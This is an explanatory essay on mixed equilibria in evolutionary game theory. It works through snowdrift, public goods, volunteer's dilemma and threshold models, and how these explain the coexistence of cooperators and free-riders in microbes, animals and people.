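# Partial cooperation at mixed equilibria as an explanation of cooperation in microbes, animals and people

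## What a mixed equilibrium is and what it is meant to explain

In many groups of living things, some members give something up to produce a benefit, others (free-riders) use the benefit without contributing, and both kinds persist. *Staphylococcus* bacteria secrete a penicillin-destroying enzyme that protects both the cells that make it and neighbours that do not. In a meerkat group, a few animals watch for predators while the rest feed. Hauert's *Mathematical Models of Cooperation* gives both as examples of a social dilemma, where the individual's interest conflicts with the group's. Natural selection ought to remove the contributors if only they make a sacrifice, and if something protects them, it is not obvious why the free-riders are still there.

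One proposed answer is a mixed equilibrium, a stable state in which cooperation and non-cooperation both persist with equal average payoffs, because each has the higher payoff when it is rare.

A cooperator is any individual, whether a bacterium or a person, that does something that benefits others at some disadvantage to itself. The term does not imply intention or goodwill. A public good is a benefit open to group members whether or not they helped to produce it. Economists use the term more strictly. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Game theory of public goods in one-shot social dilemmas without assortment*, define a pure public good as one from which nobody can be excluded and which one user does not deplete for the next. An alarm call comes close to meeting this definition. A secreted enzyme fits less well, because molecules that one cell uses are lost to others, but biologists commonly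 use the looser sense.

### Two games

Most work on the evolution of cooperation starts from the prisoner's dilemma. Two individuals meet, and each either cooperates or defects, meaning it does not cooperate. A cooperator loses c and gives its partner a larger benefit b. An individual avoids losing c by defecting, whatever its partner does, so selection favours defection, even though two cooperators would each gain b − c and two defectors would gain nothing.

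The snowdrift game changes two of these assumptions. The cooperator also benefits from its own act, and two cooperators share the effort. The game is named after a story in which two drivers are stuck on opposite sides of a snowdrift. Getting home is worth b to each driver, and clearing the road takes a total effort of c. If both shovel, each does half the work. If only one shovels, that driver does all the work and both get home. If neither shovels, neither gets home.

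| Whose payoff | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game | Snowdrift game with b = 4, c = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator facing a cooperator | b − c | b − c/2 | 3 |
| Cooperator facing a non-cooperator | −c | b − c | 2 |
| Non-cooperator facing a cooperator | b | b | 4 |
| Non-cooperator facing a non-cooperator | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, a player still does better by defecting (4 rather than 3). Against a defector, a player now does better by cooperating (2 rather than 0), since a lone shoveller at least gets home. The best reply is therefore always the opposite of what the partner does.

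### From payoffs to a stable share

To get from single encounters to the make-up of a population, biologists use the replicator equation of Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*. Suppose that a very large population contains a share x of cooperators, that individuals meet at random, and that payoffs translate directly into growth rates. Write fC and fD for the average payoffs of cooperators and non-cooperators. The share of cooperators then changes at the rate

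dx/dt = x(1 − x)(fC − fD).

The type with the higher average payoff becomes more common, and change stops when the two payoffs are equal or one type has disappeared. Taylor and Jonker derived the equation for this change by assuming that offspring use their parent's strategy, but they pointed out that individuals switching to more successful strategies would produce the same tendency. The equation is therefore used in studies of human learning as well as in genetics.

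In the snowdrift game a cooperator meets another cooperator with probability x and a non-cooperator with probability 1 − x, so

fC = x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2,

fD = xb,

fC − fD = (b − c) − x(b − c/2).

The last line is the whole argument in small. When cooperators are very rare, cooperating has an advantage of b − c. The advantage shrinks steadily as cooperators become common, and when nearly everyone cooperates it has turned into a disadvantage of c/2. It passes through zero exactly once, at

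x* = (b − c)/(b − c/2).

With b = 4 and c = 2, the stable share of cooperators is 2/3. If an accident pushes the share down to one half, cooperators average 2.5 and non-cooperators 2, so cooperators increase. If it pushes the share up to nine tenths, cooperators average 2.9 and non-cooperators 3.6, so cooperators decline. Biologists call this pattern negative frequency dependence: a type's relative fitness falls as the type becomes more common. Its characteristic sign is reciprocal invasion, in which each type increases when it is rare among the other.

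At x* the average payoff is 2.67, compared with 3 in a population of only cooperators. The loss comes from pairs of non-cooperators, which earn nothing and make up one in nine random pairs when the share of cooperators is 2/3. Any other pair earns a total of 2b − c (here 6), whether one partner does all the work or both share it. *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game* (Doebeli and Hauert, 2005) therefore still classes the snowdrift game as a social dilemma, though a milder one than the Prisoner's Dilemma.

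The stable share of cooperators falls as the cost of cooperating rises. With b at 4, the share is 86 percent at a cost of 1, 67 percent at a cost of 2, 40 percent at a cost of 3 and zero at a cost of 4. Above 4, a lone cooperator loses by cooperating, so the payoffs have the same order as in the prisoner's dilemma and the share stays at zero.

### Evolutionary stability and equal payoffs

An older way of describing such an outcome does without any equation of change. Maynard Smith and Price (1973), in *The logic of Animal Conflict*, introduced the evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS: a strategy that, once most of the population has adopted it, no rare alternative can invade. Maynard Smith (1974), in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts*, stated the test formally. Let E(J, I) be the payoff to strategy J when it plays against I. Then I is an ESS if, for every alternative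 J, either

E(I, I) > E(J, I), or

E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

The second line applies when a mutant does exactly as well against residents as residents do against each other. Residents must then do better against mutants than mutants do against each other.

In the snowdrift game, "always cooperate" and "always defect" both fail this test. The rule "cooperate with probability 2/3" passes, but only through the clause on ties, because every strategy earns 2.67 against opponents who follow that rule. The rule earns 3.33 against pure cooperators, who earn 3 against each other, and 1.33 against pure defectors, who earn nothing against each other.

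Bishop and Cannings proved in 1978 that such a tie holds at every mixed ESS, meaning that all the pure strategies in the mixture earn the same payoff against it. If one of them earned more than another, a mutant that used only the better one would spread, and the mixture would not be stable. Szabó and Fáth's review *Evolutionary games on graphs* presents the theorem with a companion result, which implies that none of those pure strategies can be an ESS by itself.

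Equal payoffs are therefore necessary but not sufficient for a mixed equilibrium. In the stag hunt, a game in which each player does best by doing what their partner does, both types also have equal payoffs at one mixture, but that mixture is unstable. If either type rises even slightly above its share in the mixture, it keeps increasing until the other is gone. A population with a stable mixture, meanwhile, will show unequal payoffs while it recovers from a disturbance. A single measurement of payoffs is therefore weaker evidence of a stable mixture than seeing the population return to it after a disturbance.

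### Fixed types or variable individuals

A share of two thirds can arise in more than one way. Two thirds of the individuals might always cooperate while the rest never do, which is called a polymorphism. Or every individual might cooperate at random with probability 2/3, which is called a mixed strategy. In a very large population, a random partner cooperates with probability 2/3 in both cases, so the payoffs are identical. Taylor and Jonker's mathematics therefore does not distinguish between the two.

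An observer can tell a polymorphism from a mixed strategy by comparing offspring. In a polymorphism, the offspring of cooperators cooperate more than the offspring of non-cooperators, and a geneticist may be able to find the genes responsible. Under a mixed strategy, the two groups of offspring have no such inherited difference.

Selection can also act differently on pure and mixed strategists. In *Pure versus mixed strategists*, Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith (1998) found subtle selective pressures that separate the two in a series of models, ending with contests in a finite population. Finite numbers matter because no individual meets itself, so in a group of three with two cooperators, each cooperator faces one cooperator and one non-cooperator, while the non-cooperator faces two cooperators. In *The Evolution of Strategy Variation*, Orzack and Hines (2005) used simulations to test how often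 evolution settles on the single flexible type that the term ESS suggests. They found that the probability was generally much lower than earlier work had reported, and that it varied with population size, the kind of competition and the strategies present at the start.

Behaviour can also vary without a mixed equilibrium. In *Mixed strategies*, a chapter of his 1982 book, Maynard Smith distinguished a true mixed strategy, whose actions do equally well, from a rule of the form "in situation 1 do A, in situation 2 do B". Under such a rule, some individuals are making the best of a bad job and need not do as well as the others. His example is the Harris sparrow. Its winter flocks contain dark birds that dominate and pale birds that give way, but the presence of both kinds does not show that they do equally well. The meerkats raise the same difficulty, since how much a meerkat loses by standing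 guard depends on how hungry it is. Researchers cannot distinguish such condition-dependent behaviour from a mixed equilibrium just by counting who contributes.

### From fighting to helping

The theory began with Maynard Smith and Price asking why animals of the same species so seldom fight to the death. They objected to the usual answer, that restraint is good for the species. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five strategies, including Hawk, which always attacks dangerously, and Mouse, which never does and runs from any opponent that does. The stable strategy in this simulation was Retaliator, which fights by convention until its opponent escalates, rather than a mixture. But Hawk and Mouse each did better than the other when rare, which is what a stable mixture of the two requires. A Hawk among Mice averaged 80 points to the Mice's 29, and a Mouse among Hawks averaged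 19.5 to the Hawks' −19.5. Without the other three strategies, Hawk and Mouse would earn equal average payoffs in a population of about 43 percent Mouse.

The same paper did contain an explicit mixture in a second model, where contestants cannot injure each other and whichever holds out longer wins. No fixed limit on persistence is stable, because a rival can always gain by holding out slightly longer or by giving up at once. In the stable population, the limits follow an exponential distribution, with many short and a few very long. Maynard Smith and Price noted that the limits could vary between individuals, or within each individual from one contest to the next.

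Later treatments reduced the fighting model to two strategies, Hawk and Dove. If the harm from injury outweighs the value of the prize, neither a population of Hawks nor one of Doves is stable, and the two coexist. The payoffs rank in the same order as in the snowdrift game, with Dove as the cooperator. Philosophers and political scientists knew the game as Chicken, and the snowdrift version goes back to a 1986 book by the economist Robert Sugden. Doebeli and Hauert thought biologists had studied the game thoroughly as a model of conflict but greatly underrated it as a model of cooperation. Archetti and Scheuring went further, arguing that a disproportionate interest in the prisoner's dilemma had led the field to overlook mixed equilibria altogether.

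This is partly fair. Hauert notes that nobody has really established that the animals or microbes in the standard natural examples are playing a prisoner's dilemma. But we also know too little about the payoffs to establish that they are playing a snowdrift game.

### Persistence, amount and origin

A model of this kind might explain that cooperation persists, how much of it there is, or how it began. Authors do not always distinguish between these, and evidence for one may have little bearing on the others.

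The model can explain why cooperation persists with the fewest assumptions. The payoffs need only be ordered so that cooperating is the better reply to a non-cooperator and defecting is the better reply to a cooperator. Cooperation then survives without kin selection or reciprocity, which biologists usually invoke to explain it in the prisoner's dilemma. As Archetti and Scheuring remark, the open problem is then how the number of cooperators could rise.

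The amount of cooperation is much harder to predict, since it depends on the sizes of the payoffs and the exact form of the game. If a cooperator always bears the full cost, even when its partner cooperates too, it earns b − c against anyone, and the stable share of cooperators becomes (b − c)/b. With b = 4 and c = 2, that is one half instead of two thirds, and the share changes again in larger groups. Field workers rarely have the data to choose between such versions. According to EvoLudo, Hauert's collection of interactive tutorials, even ranking the payoffs is often difficult. As the cost rises from zero to the full value of the benefit, the predicted share falls from one to zero, so some ratio of cost to benefit will fit any observed share. A match is therefore evidence for the model only if the researcher measured the payoffs independently.

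The two-type model explains little about how the two types arose. It shows that a rare cooperator can spread once mutation has produced one, but the replicator equation cannot create a type that is absent, and the model assumes that individuals come in two kinds with nothing in between. Hauert's chapter drops that assumption and lets each individual invest any amount between zero and a maximum, with small mutations up or down. Benefits depend on the two partners' combined investment, and costs on one's own. In two of the chapter's worked cases, the population evolves to investing 60 percent of the maximum. In one, mutants on either side of that point do worse, and everyone goes on contributing an intermediate amount. In the other, mutants on either side do better, and the population splits into high and low contributors, which gives a possible origin for the two types.

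The split is not inevitable, and it can reverse. Sasaki and Okada (2015), in *Cheating is evolutionarily assimilated with cooperation in the continuous snowdrift game*, analysed populations that already contained different types and found that gradual change in the size of contributions often merged cooperators and "cheaters" into a single type.

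## Models of larger groups and what they predict

The snowdrift game has two players, but a meerkat's alarm call reaches its whole group and a secreted enzyme reaches every cell within range. Archetti and Scheuring stress that results for pairs do not automatically apply to larger groups. In a group, the value of one more contribution can depend on how many others already contribute, and the form of that dependence determines whether a mixed equilibrium exists.

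### When every contribution adds the same amount

The standard group model is the linear public goods game. Each contributor in a group of N adds c to a common pool, the pool is multiplied by r, and all N members share it equally. If i members contribute, a non-contributor receives rci/N and a contributor nets rci/N − c.

Suppose that one member switches to contributing. The pool grows by rc, of which that member gets back one Nth, so its payoff changes by

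rc/N − c = c(r/N − 1).

Contributing lowers a member's own earnings whenever the multiplier r is smaller than the group size N. In a group of five with a multiplier of 3, a member who contributes 1 gets back 0.60 of it. Each member would earn 2 if everyone contributed and nothing if nobody did, yet each does better by withholding.

The expression does not include the number of other contributors, so a rare contributor loses as much as a common one. This means there is no negative frequency dependence and no mixture. Selection removes contributors when r is below N and non-contributors when r is above it. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, point out that in an unstructured population one such game is equivalent to a two-player prisoner's dilemma with each of the other members. Enlarging the group therefore adds nothing new as long as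 the benefit stays linear.

Archetti and Scheuring knew of no linear public good in nature, only artificial ones in experiments with people. An enzyme's effect usually levels off as its concentration rises, and a few extra hunters may make little difference once there are enough to bring down the prey.

### Diminishing and increasing returns

Motro (1991), in *Co-operation and defection*, used the example of a flock looking for food patches that are rich but hard to find. Birds that search expend effort and take risks, and the others can feed at any patch the searchers find. Each extra searcher speeds up discovery, but not necessarily by the same amount.

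The marginal benefit m(j) is the increase in every member's benefit when one more individual contributes alongside j others. The new contributor gains m(j) − c. In the linear game, m(j) is always rc/N. Motro kept the cost c fixed and let m(j) fall or rise with j.

If returns diminish, each contribution is worth less than the one before. Nobody contributes if the cost c is at least m(0), because even a lone contributor would not gain. Everybody contributes if c is no more than m(N − 1). If c lies between these limits, a lone contributor gains but the last one to join loses, so the population settles at a stable mixture. If returns increase, m(0) is less than m(N − 1), and a value of c between them produces two stable states, one in which everybody contributes and one in which nobody does.

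Whenever returns only diminish or only increase, two comparisons are enough to predict the outcome:

| A lone contributor | The last member to join | Stable outcome | Two-player counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loses | Loses | Nobody contributes | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Gains | Loses | Mixture | Snowdrift game |
| Loses | Gains | Everybody or nobody, depending on the start | Stag hunt |
| Gains | Gains | Everybody contributes | No dilemma for the individual |

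Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006), in *Synergy and discounting of cooperation in social dilemmas*, turned this into a model with an exact solution. The first contributor produces a benefit b, which the N members share equally. The second produces wb, the third w²b, and so on. Returns diminish if w is below 1 (discounting) and increase if w is above 1 (synergy).

The value of a contribution to each member is now (b/N)w^j. In a randomly formed group, each of the other N − 1 members multiplies that value by w if it contributes, which happens with probability x, and leaves it unchanged otherwise. The average factor per member is 1 − x + wx, so

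fC − fD = (b/N)(1 − x + wx)^(N−1) − c.

Setting this to zero gives the share of contributors at the mixed equilibrium:

x* = [1 − (cN/b)^(1/(N−1))]/(1 − w).

The equilibrium exists and is stable when cN/b lies between w^(N−1) and 1. With b = 10, c = 1 and groups of five, 32 percent contribute if each contribution is worth half the previous one (w = 0.5). The share rises to 80 percent at w = 0.8, and everyone contributes at w = 0.9. The share is therefore very sensitive to how quickly the value of each further contribution falls.

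Group size matters just as much. With w at 0.8 and the same b and c, everyone contributes in groups of four, 80 percent in groups of five, 49 percent in groups of six, 16 percent in groups of eight and nobody in groups of ten. Larger groups divide each contribution among more members and contain more individuals who may already have supplied the most valuable part of the good.

In all of these models, a non-contributor earns exactly c more than a contributor in the same group. Their average payoffs can still be equal because a contributor adds to the benefit of its own group. If a contributor and a non-contributor have the same companions, the contributor's group has one more contributor, and at the mixed equilibrium the extra benefit is worth c on average. Hauert and McAvoy describe this as a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a difference found within every group disappears or reverses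 in the averages across groups.

A researcher who compares members of the same group will therefore find that free-riders do better than contributors, even when the mixture is stable. The effect also depends on having many groups. If one group contains the whole population, a contribution raises everyone's payoff equally, so contributors still earn c less than free-riders and selection removes them. These models assume that contributors have no private share, meaning they keep no part of the public good for themselves.

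### When one volunteer is enough

The volunteer's dilemma, which Diekmann described in 1985, is the most extreme form of diminishing returns. A single volunteer secures a benefit b for every member of the group, and further volunteers add nothing. Each volunteer loses c, which is smaller than b, however many others volunteer. An alarm call is one example.

A volunteer is certain of b − c. A member who does not volunteer gets b unless all N − 1 others also hold back, which happens with probability (1 − x)^(N−1). The two payoffs are equal when

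b − c = b[1 − (1 − x)^(N−1)], or (1 − x)^(N−1) = c/b.

Solving for x gives

x* = 1 − (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The mixture is stable because the advantage of volunteering, b(1 − x)^(N−1) − c, shrinks as volunteers become more common. With two players, the equilibrium share of volunteers is (b − c)/b, the same as the share of cooperators in the version of the snowdrift game where a cooperator always bears the full cost.

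With a cost of one tenth of the benefit, the equilibrium changes with group size as follows:

| Group size | Share who volunteer | Average number of volunteers | Groups with no volunteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1.8 | 1% |
| 5 | 44% | 2.2 | 6% |
| 20 | 11% | 2.3 | 9% |

A group of 20 is about nine times as likely as a pair to have no volunteer, even though it has ten times as many potential volunteers. As groups grow further, the chance that nobody volunteers approaches c/b, which is 10 percent here. The average payoff is b − c at every group size, so members gain nothing from having more companions. Experimenters have since tested the effect of group size on people.

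Even in a version of the model where volunteers split the cost c equally, the fraction of volunteers falls roughly in proportion to 1/N. Archetti and Scheuring call this fraction negligible in groups of hundreds.

### When one contributor is not enough

Some tasks fail unless several individuals take part. Bach and colleagues analysed the simplest case, which has three players and needs two contributors. If at least two contribute, all three receive a benefit b. Each contributor loses c whether or not the effort succeeds.

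A player's own contribution changes the result only if exactly one of the other two contributes. The probability of that is 2x(1 − x), so the average advantage of contributing is

fC − fD = 2bx(1 − x) − c.

This is zero at two points,

x± = ½ ± ½√(1 − 2c/b).

With c/b = 0.32, the square root is 0.6 and the two points are 0.2 and 0.8. If fewer than 20 percent of the population contribute, a contributor seldom finds the one partner it needs, so contributors do worse than non-contributors and die out. Between 20 and 80 percent, a contribution is often decisive and contributors increase. Above 80 percent, the other two players usually manage without help and contributors decline. The lower point is therefore an unstable threshold that contributors must exceed to spread, and the upper point is a stable mixture.

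Suppose 80 percent of a population contributes and the cost slowly rises from 0.32 of the benefit. The share of contributors first falls, reaching 60 percent when the cost is 0.48 of the benefit. But the chance of being decisive never exceeds one half, so once the cost passes half the benefit, contributors do worse than non-contributors whatever their share, and they disappear. Cooperation does not recover if the cost then returns to 0.32, because the share of contributors is now zero and would have to start above 20 percent. Even at a cost of 0.1, it would have to start above about 5 percent. The state of such a population depends on its history as well as on present conditions, which physicists call hysteresis.

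The same reasoning applies to any group of N that needs k contributors. A contribution is decisive when exactly k − 1 of the others contribute. The probability of this depends on how common contributing is, and a mixture exists only if c/b is below the maximum of that probability. The limit is 50 percent for two out of three, but about 18 percent for ten out of 20, because one individual is less likely to be decisive in a larger group. When c is 5 percent of b, the group of 20 has a starting threshold of about 30 percent and a stable mixture of about 65 percent. If all N must contribute, nobody can free-ride on a success, and the only stable states are those in which everybody contributes or nobody does.

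Having some non-contributors may raise the average payoff in a threshold game, because the group then makes fewer unnecessary contributions. In the three-player example with c/b = 0.32, the average payoff is 0.68b when everyone contributes and about 0.69b when 94 percent do. The stable mixture averages 0.64b, so selection does not maximize the average payoff. Archetti and Scheuring found that in some cases the stable mixture can be very close to the best one. But in the two-player snowdrift game, the average is highest when everyone cooperates. An experiment in which mixed groups do best therefore contradicts that game's prediction, but not game theory in general.

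### The S-shaped benefit

The linear game and the threshold game look like unrelated models. Archetti and Scheuring (2011), in *Coexistence of cooperation and defection in public goods games*, treated them as opposite ends of one family. The benefit follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again as further contributions become redundant. With i contributors, each member receives

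b[a(i) − a(0)]/[a(N) − a(0)], where a(i) = 1/(1 + e^(s(k−i))).

The number k marks the middle of the steep part, and s sets how steep it is. As s becomes very large, the curve becomes a step and the game becomes a threshold game. As s approaches zero, the curve becomes a straight line and the game becomes linear. Moving k towards zero gives diminishing returns throughout, and moving it towards N gives increasing returns.

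Unless the benefit curve is almost straight, changing its steepness moves the mixed equilibrium only slightly. Archetti and Scheuring concluded that the threshold game is a good approximation to many social dilemmas and that the linear game is a rare special case. Since biological benefits are usually curved, they regarded coexistence of cooperators and non-cooperators as the typical outcome, even without kin selection or reciprocity. They therefore warned biologists against treating coexistence as evidence of assortment, the tendency of cooperators to meet each other more often than they would by chance.

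The warning is sound, but the claim about what is typical goes further than the mathematics. A curved benefit makes a mixture possible, and the cost must also fall in the right range. Archetti (2018), in *How to Analyze Models of Nonlinear Public Goods*, worked out these ranges for the S-shaped curve. When the steep part comes early, with fewer than half the group contributing, lowering the cost takes the population through four regimes:

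1. Nobody contributes.
2. Either nobody contributes or the population reaches a mixture, depending on the start.
3. The population reaches a mixture from any start.
4. Everybody contributes.

When the steep part comes late, the third regime has no mixture at all, and the population ends with either everybody or nobody contributing.

Larger groups narrow the range further. If s measures steepness relative to the fraction of the group that contributes, the curve's greatest slope is s/4 times the maximum benefit. Each individual is 1/N of the group, so its contribution can add at most about s/(4N) of the maximum benefit. With s = 10, what a contributor gives up must be worth less than roughly 2.5 percent of the maximum benefit in a group of 100, and less than 0.25 percent in a group of 1,000. For microbes whose secretions reach thousands of neighbours, a mixture of this kind requires that producers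 give up very little, that the curve be very steep, or that producers keep a private share of the benefit.

The shape of a benefit curve matters only over the range of production that natural groups reach. An enzyme's benefit may level off at high concentrations, but if natural groups never produce that much, the benefit is close to linear over their range. Showing that mixed equilibria are the rule would take measurements of both cost and benefit in many species. Archetti and Scheuring acknowledged that these quantities are tricky to measure and that experiments up to then had allowed only qualitative tests.

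### Finding equilibria by counting sign changes

In larger groups the equation fC = fD usually has no simple solution, because it is a polynomial of degree up to N − 1 and no general formula exists above degree four. Peña, Lehmann and Nöldeke (2013) showed in *Gains from switching and evolutionary stability in multi-player matrix games* that the pattern of equilibria can often be found without solving the equation.

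The method starts with a list of what an individual would gain by switching from non-cooperation to cooperation when 0, 1, 2 and so on up to N − 1 of its companions cooperate. In the models above, these gains are m(0) − c, m(1) − c and so on. The average advantage of cooperating in the whole population is a weighted average of the entries, with weights that depend on x. Mathematicians know this kind of expression as a Bernstein polynomial, and two of its properties do the work:

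- The first non-zero entry has the same sign as the advantage of cooperating when cooperators are rare, and the last has the same sign as the advantage when they are common.
- The advantage crosses zero as many times as the list changes sign, or fewer by an even number.

In the linear game with r below N, every entry is negative and nobody cooperates. In the volunteer's dilemma, the first entry is b − c and all the others are −c. The entries change sign once, from positive to negative, so there is exactly one mixed equilibrium, and it is stable. This is true even if the cost varies with the number of volunteers, as long as the cost is always positive and a lone volunteer gains.

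The three-player threshold game has the list −c, b − c, −c. The sign changes twice, so the average advantage may cross zero twice or not at all. It crosses twice only if the cost is small enough for the average advantage to rise above zero.

A small change to the game can remove the starting threshold. Suppose that contributors lose c only if the effort succeeds, a case that economists have studied. The entries in the list for the three-player game then become 0, b − c, −c. Because the first entry is no longer negative, the population at c/b = 0.32 reaches about 81 percent contributors from any positive start. In the original game it reached nearly the same mixture, but only if it began above 20 percent.

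Peña and colleagues also applied the method to repeated interactions. In one model, some individuals always defect, while others contribute in the first round and continue only if enough members contributed in the previous round. With enough repetition, this game can have the same pattern as a threshold game, with a stable mixture of the two types. Finding a mixed equilibrium therefore does not show that reciprocity is absent.

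The method suits field research because it is easier to establish whether contributing leaves an individual better or worse off than to measure exact payoffs. If a biologist could show that individuals do better by contributing when few others in their group contribute, but not once contributors exceed some number, a stable mixture of contributors and non-contributors would follow, at least in a large population with randomly formed groups.

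### Returns that vary with the number of contributors

Recent models keep the common pool of the linear game but let its multiplier change. Hauert and McAvoy let it rise or fall in a straight line from r₁ with one contributor to r_N when all N contribute. The possible mixture is then

x* = (N − r₁)/[2(r_N − r₁)].

In a group of five where each contributor gives 1, suppose the multiplier falls from 8 with one contributor to 4 with five. The total pool is then 8, 14, 18, 20 and 20 as the number of contributors rises, so the fifth adds nothing. The first contribution brings each member 1.6, more than the contributor gave, but the third brings each only 0.8. The population settles at 37.5 percent contributors. If the multiplier rises with participation instead, an equilibrium between 0 and 1 is unstable, and populations end with everybody contributing if they start above it and nobody contributing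 if they start below it.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns*, let the multiplier depend in any way on the number of contributors. They studied finite populations where payoffs only weakly affect reproduction or imitation and mutations are very rare. In these populations, the only multiplier that affects the long-run frequency of cooperation is the one that applies when everyone in the group contributes. In a population of 100 with groups of five, cooperation is the more common strategy if that multiplier exceeds about 5.2.

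This seems to conflict with Hauert and McAvoy's formula, in which r₁ matters as well. The two differ because, under weak selection, the result depends on the advantage of contributing summed over all possible shares of contributors. The steps in the benefit add up to the total at full contribution, so their individual sizes cancel out. With very rare mutation, the population is nearly always uniform, and the long-run frequency is the share of time it consists entirely of cooperators. Wang and colleagues therefore do not address stable coexistence. Hauert and McAvoy found that under strong selection a mixture can last so long that the population can no longer be assumed to be uniform between mutations.

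Individuals may also belong to groups of different sizes. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) combines pairs and trios in one population, using the discounting model for both. If returns diminish in both or increase in both, the possible outcomes are the same as before. If they diminish in one and increase in the other, a stable mixture can exist alongside stable full cooperation. Two populations under identical conditions could then differ permanently, with one mixed and the other fully cooperative.

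Contributors may also change the environment that sets their returns. In the model in *Nonlinear Public Goods Game in Dynamical Environments* (2025), this feedback can turn a steady mixture into regular oscillations, depending on how sensitive the environment is and how quickly it responds.

### Predictions

The models agree on the direction of several effects, but a threshold changes what an experimenter should expect to see:

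| Change | Diminishing returns, or one volunteer needed | Several contributors needed |
|---|---|---|
| Cost rises | Share of contributors falls gradually to zero | Share falls, then collapses from an intermediate level |
| Benefit rises | Share rises | Stable share rises and starting threshold falls |
| Group grows | Share falls | Share falls if the number needed stays the same |
| More contributors needed | Does not apply | Stable share and starting threshold both rise, until the mixture disappears |
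| Different starting share | Same final share | Mixture from above the starting threshold, zero from below it |

The equilibrium depends on cost and benefit only through their ratio. Doubling both should therefore leave the equilibrium share of contributors unchanged, although the population may approach the equilibrium at a different speed. Doubling both is a stricter test than raising the cost alone, since almost any theory predicts less cooperation when the cost rises.

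The share of contributors and the amount of public good can respond quite differently to a change in the cost of contributing. In Archetti and Scheuring's examples with groups of 20, cost has only a slight effect on the amount produced, as long as the mixture exists. The effect can be larger in small groups. In the three-player game, raising the cost from 0.32 to 0.48 of the benefit lowers the proportion of successful groups from 90 to 65 percent. An experimenter who measured only the output of a large group might therefore miss a change in the number of contributors.

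For microbes and tumour cells, group size means the number of cells that one producer's secretion reaches, which may differ from the number in a colony or flask. Faster diffusion should have the same effect as a larger group, lowering the share of producers, if it does not also change the cost or the benefit curve. Group size is easier to measure in people and animals, but larger groups may also need more contributors. If the number needed grows in proportion to the group, the share of cooperators at equilibrium may change little, but the highest cost at which cooperators and defectors can coexist is lower.

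The most direct test of a mixed equilibrium is to vary the starting share of contributors. With diminishing returns, populations that start with 1 percent and 99 percent contributors should converge on the same share, which is the reciprocal invasion described earlier. This usual version of the test can mislead in a threshold game, where rare contributors die out even though a stable mixture exists. A failed invasion from 1 percent is therefore not enough to reject a mixed equilibrium. The experimenter also has to start populations at intermediate shares and check whether they converge from both sides.

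## When the predicted mixture changes or disappears

The models so far assume a very large population that mixes at random, individuals of two fixed types, and a benefit that depends only on who is contributing at the moment. Few natural populations meet all these conditions. Relaxing them one at a time shows which ones the mixture depends on.

### Interaction between neighbours

In most spatial models, each individual occupies one site on a grid, plays the game with its nearest neighbours and competes with them to leave offspring. In EvoLudo, a neighbour can take over a site only if it earned more than the occupant, with a probability proportional to the difference. In a population that mixes at random, this rule leads to the replicator equation, so any change in the outcome comes from the grid.

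A grid helps cooperators in the prisoner's dilemma, where they would otherwise disappear, because they form compact clusters and mostly meet each other. In the snowdrift game, however, Hauert and Doebeli found in 2004 that a grid usually reduces cooperation. In a review the following year, they reported that the grid raises the share of cooperators only when the cost of cooperating is small relative to the benefit. At moderate costs it lowers the share, and at high costs cooperators die out, although they would survive under random mixing.

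The payoffs show why. With b = 4 and c = 3, random mixing gives 40 percent cooperators. On a square grid where each player has four neighbours, a line of cooperators one cell wide can grow a side branch into the surrounding defectors, because a cooperator within the line earns 7 and the defectors beside it earn 4. But a defector in the corner between the line and the branch touches two cooperators and earns 8. The cooperators next to it earn 7 on the line and 5.5 on the branch, so they cannot fill the corner. Cooperators therefore grow as threads instead of compact blocks, and defectors exploit them along the threads' long boundaries.

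EvoLudo describes this result as very robust to the shape of the grid and the timing of reproduction. It is less robust to changes in the payoffs and to movement. *Evolutionary game theory* (2009) points out that an earlier study of the hawk-dove game by Killingback and Doebeli found that space promoted cooperation. The review adds that a grid promotes cooperation in both the prisoner's dilemma and the snowdrift game when the payoff for exploiting a cooperator is low, and inhibits it when that payoff is high. In *Random mobility and spatial structure often enhance cooperation* (2008), Sicardi, Fort and colleagues left some sites empty and let individuals move at random, which could remove the inhibiting effect in the snowdrift game.

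*Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026) gives examples from the prisoner's dilemma in which competition between groups rescues cooperation only if the groups themselves are arranged in space. Nobody has yet done the same analysis for the snowdrift game, which is much more complicated.

### Goods that diffuse

A secreted molecule can reach cells well beyond the producer's immediate neighbours, but cells compete for space only with those they touch. Borenstein, Meir and colleagues (2013), in *Non-Local Interaction via Diffusible Resource Prevents Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters*, simulated this on a full grid where each dividing cell replaces one of its four neighbours. Growth rose in proportion to the local concentration of the molecule, and producing it slowed growth by a fixed amount.

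The two types never coexisted in the long term. Either one type had a steady advantage and took over, or the two were evenly matched and their shares drifted until one disappeared. Both types did persist when Borenstein and colleagues gave each a molecule that only the other could use, so the simulation was capable of showing coexistence.

Producers and non-producers compete only where their patches meet. If the molecule diffuses readily, its concentration evens out there, so cells on either side receive almost the same benefit, but only the producers lose fitness by making it. If the molecule barely diffuses, each producer keeps nearly everything it makes. Selection then favours production if this private benefit exceeds the fitness lost, however common producers are. Neither case gives the rarer type an advantage.

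Scheuring (2014), in *Diffusive Public Goods and Coexistence of Cooperators and Cheaters*, found that a benefit that levels off at high concentrations could change this, contrary to what Borenstein and colleagues had argued. In this model the cells form a single line, and when one dies, the cells on either side compete for its place. With a benefit that levels off, coexistence is typical if a dying producer stops secreting before the competition, but impossible if its last output still counts. That output reaches both competitors equally, and because the benefit levels off, it reduces the advantage the competing producer gets from being closer to other producers. Microbiologists would not normally measure this order of events, so a prediction that depends on it is fragile.

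Archetti returned to the two-dimensional grid in *Stable Heterogeneity for the Production of Diffusible Factors in Cell Populations* (2014) and varied how the molecule spreads and the shape of the benefit. How it spread made little difference. A linear benefit never allowed coexistence, a benefit with diminishing returns allowed it only in a narrow range of conditions, and an S-shaped benefit allowed it across a wide range as long as making the molecule did not reduce fitness too much.

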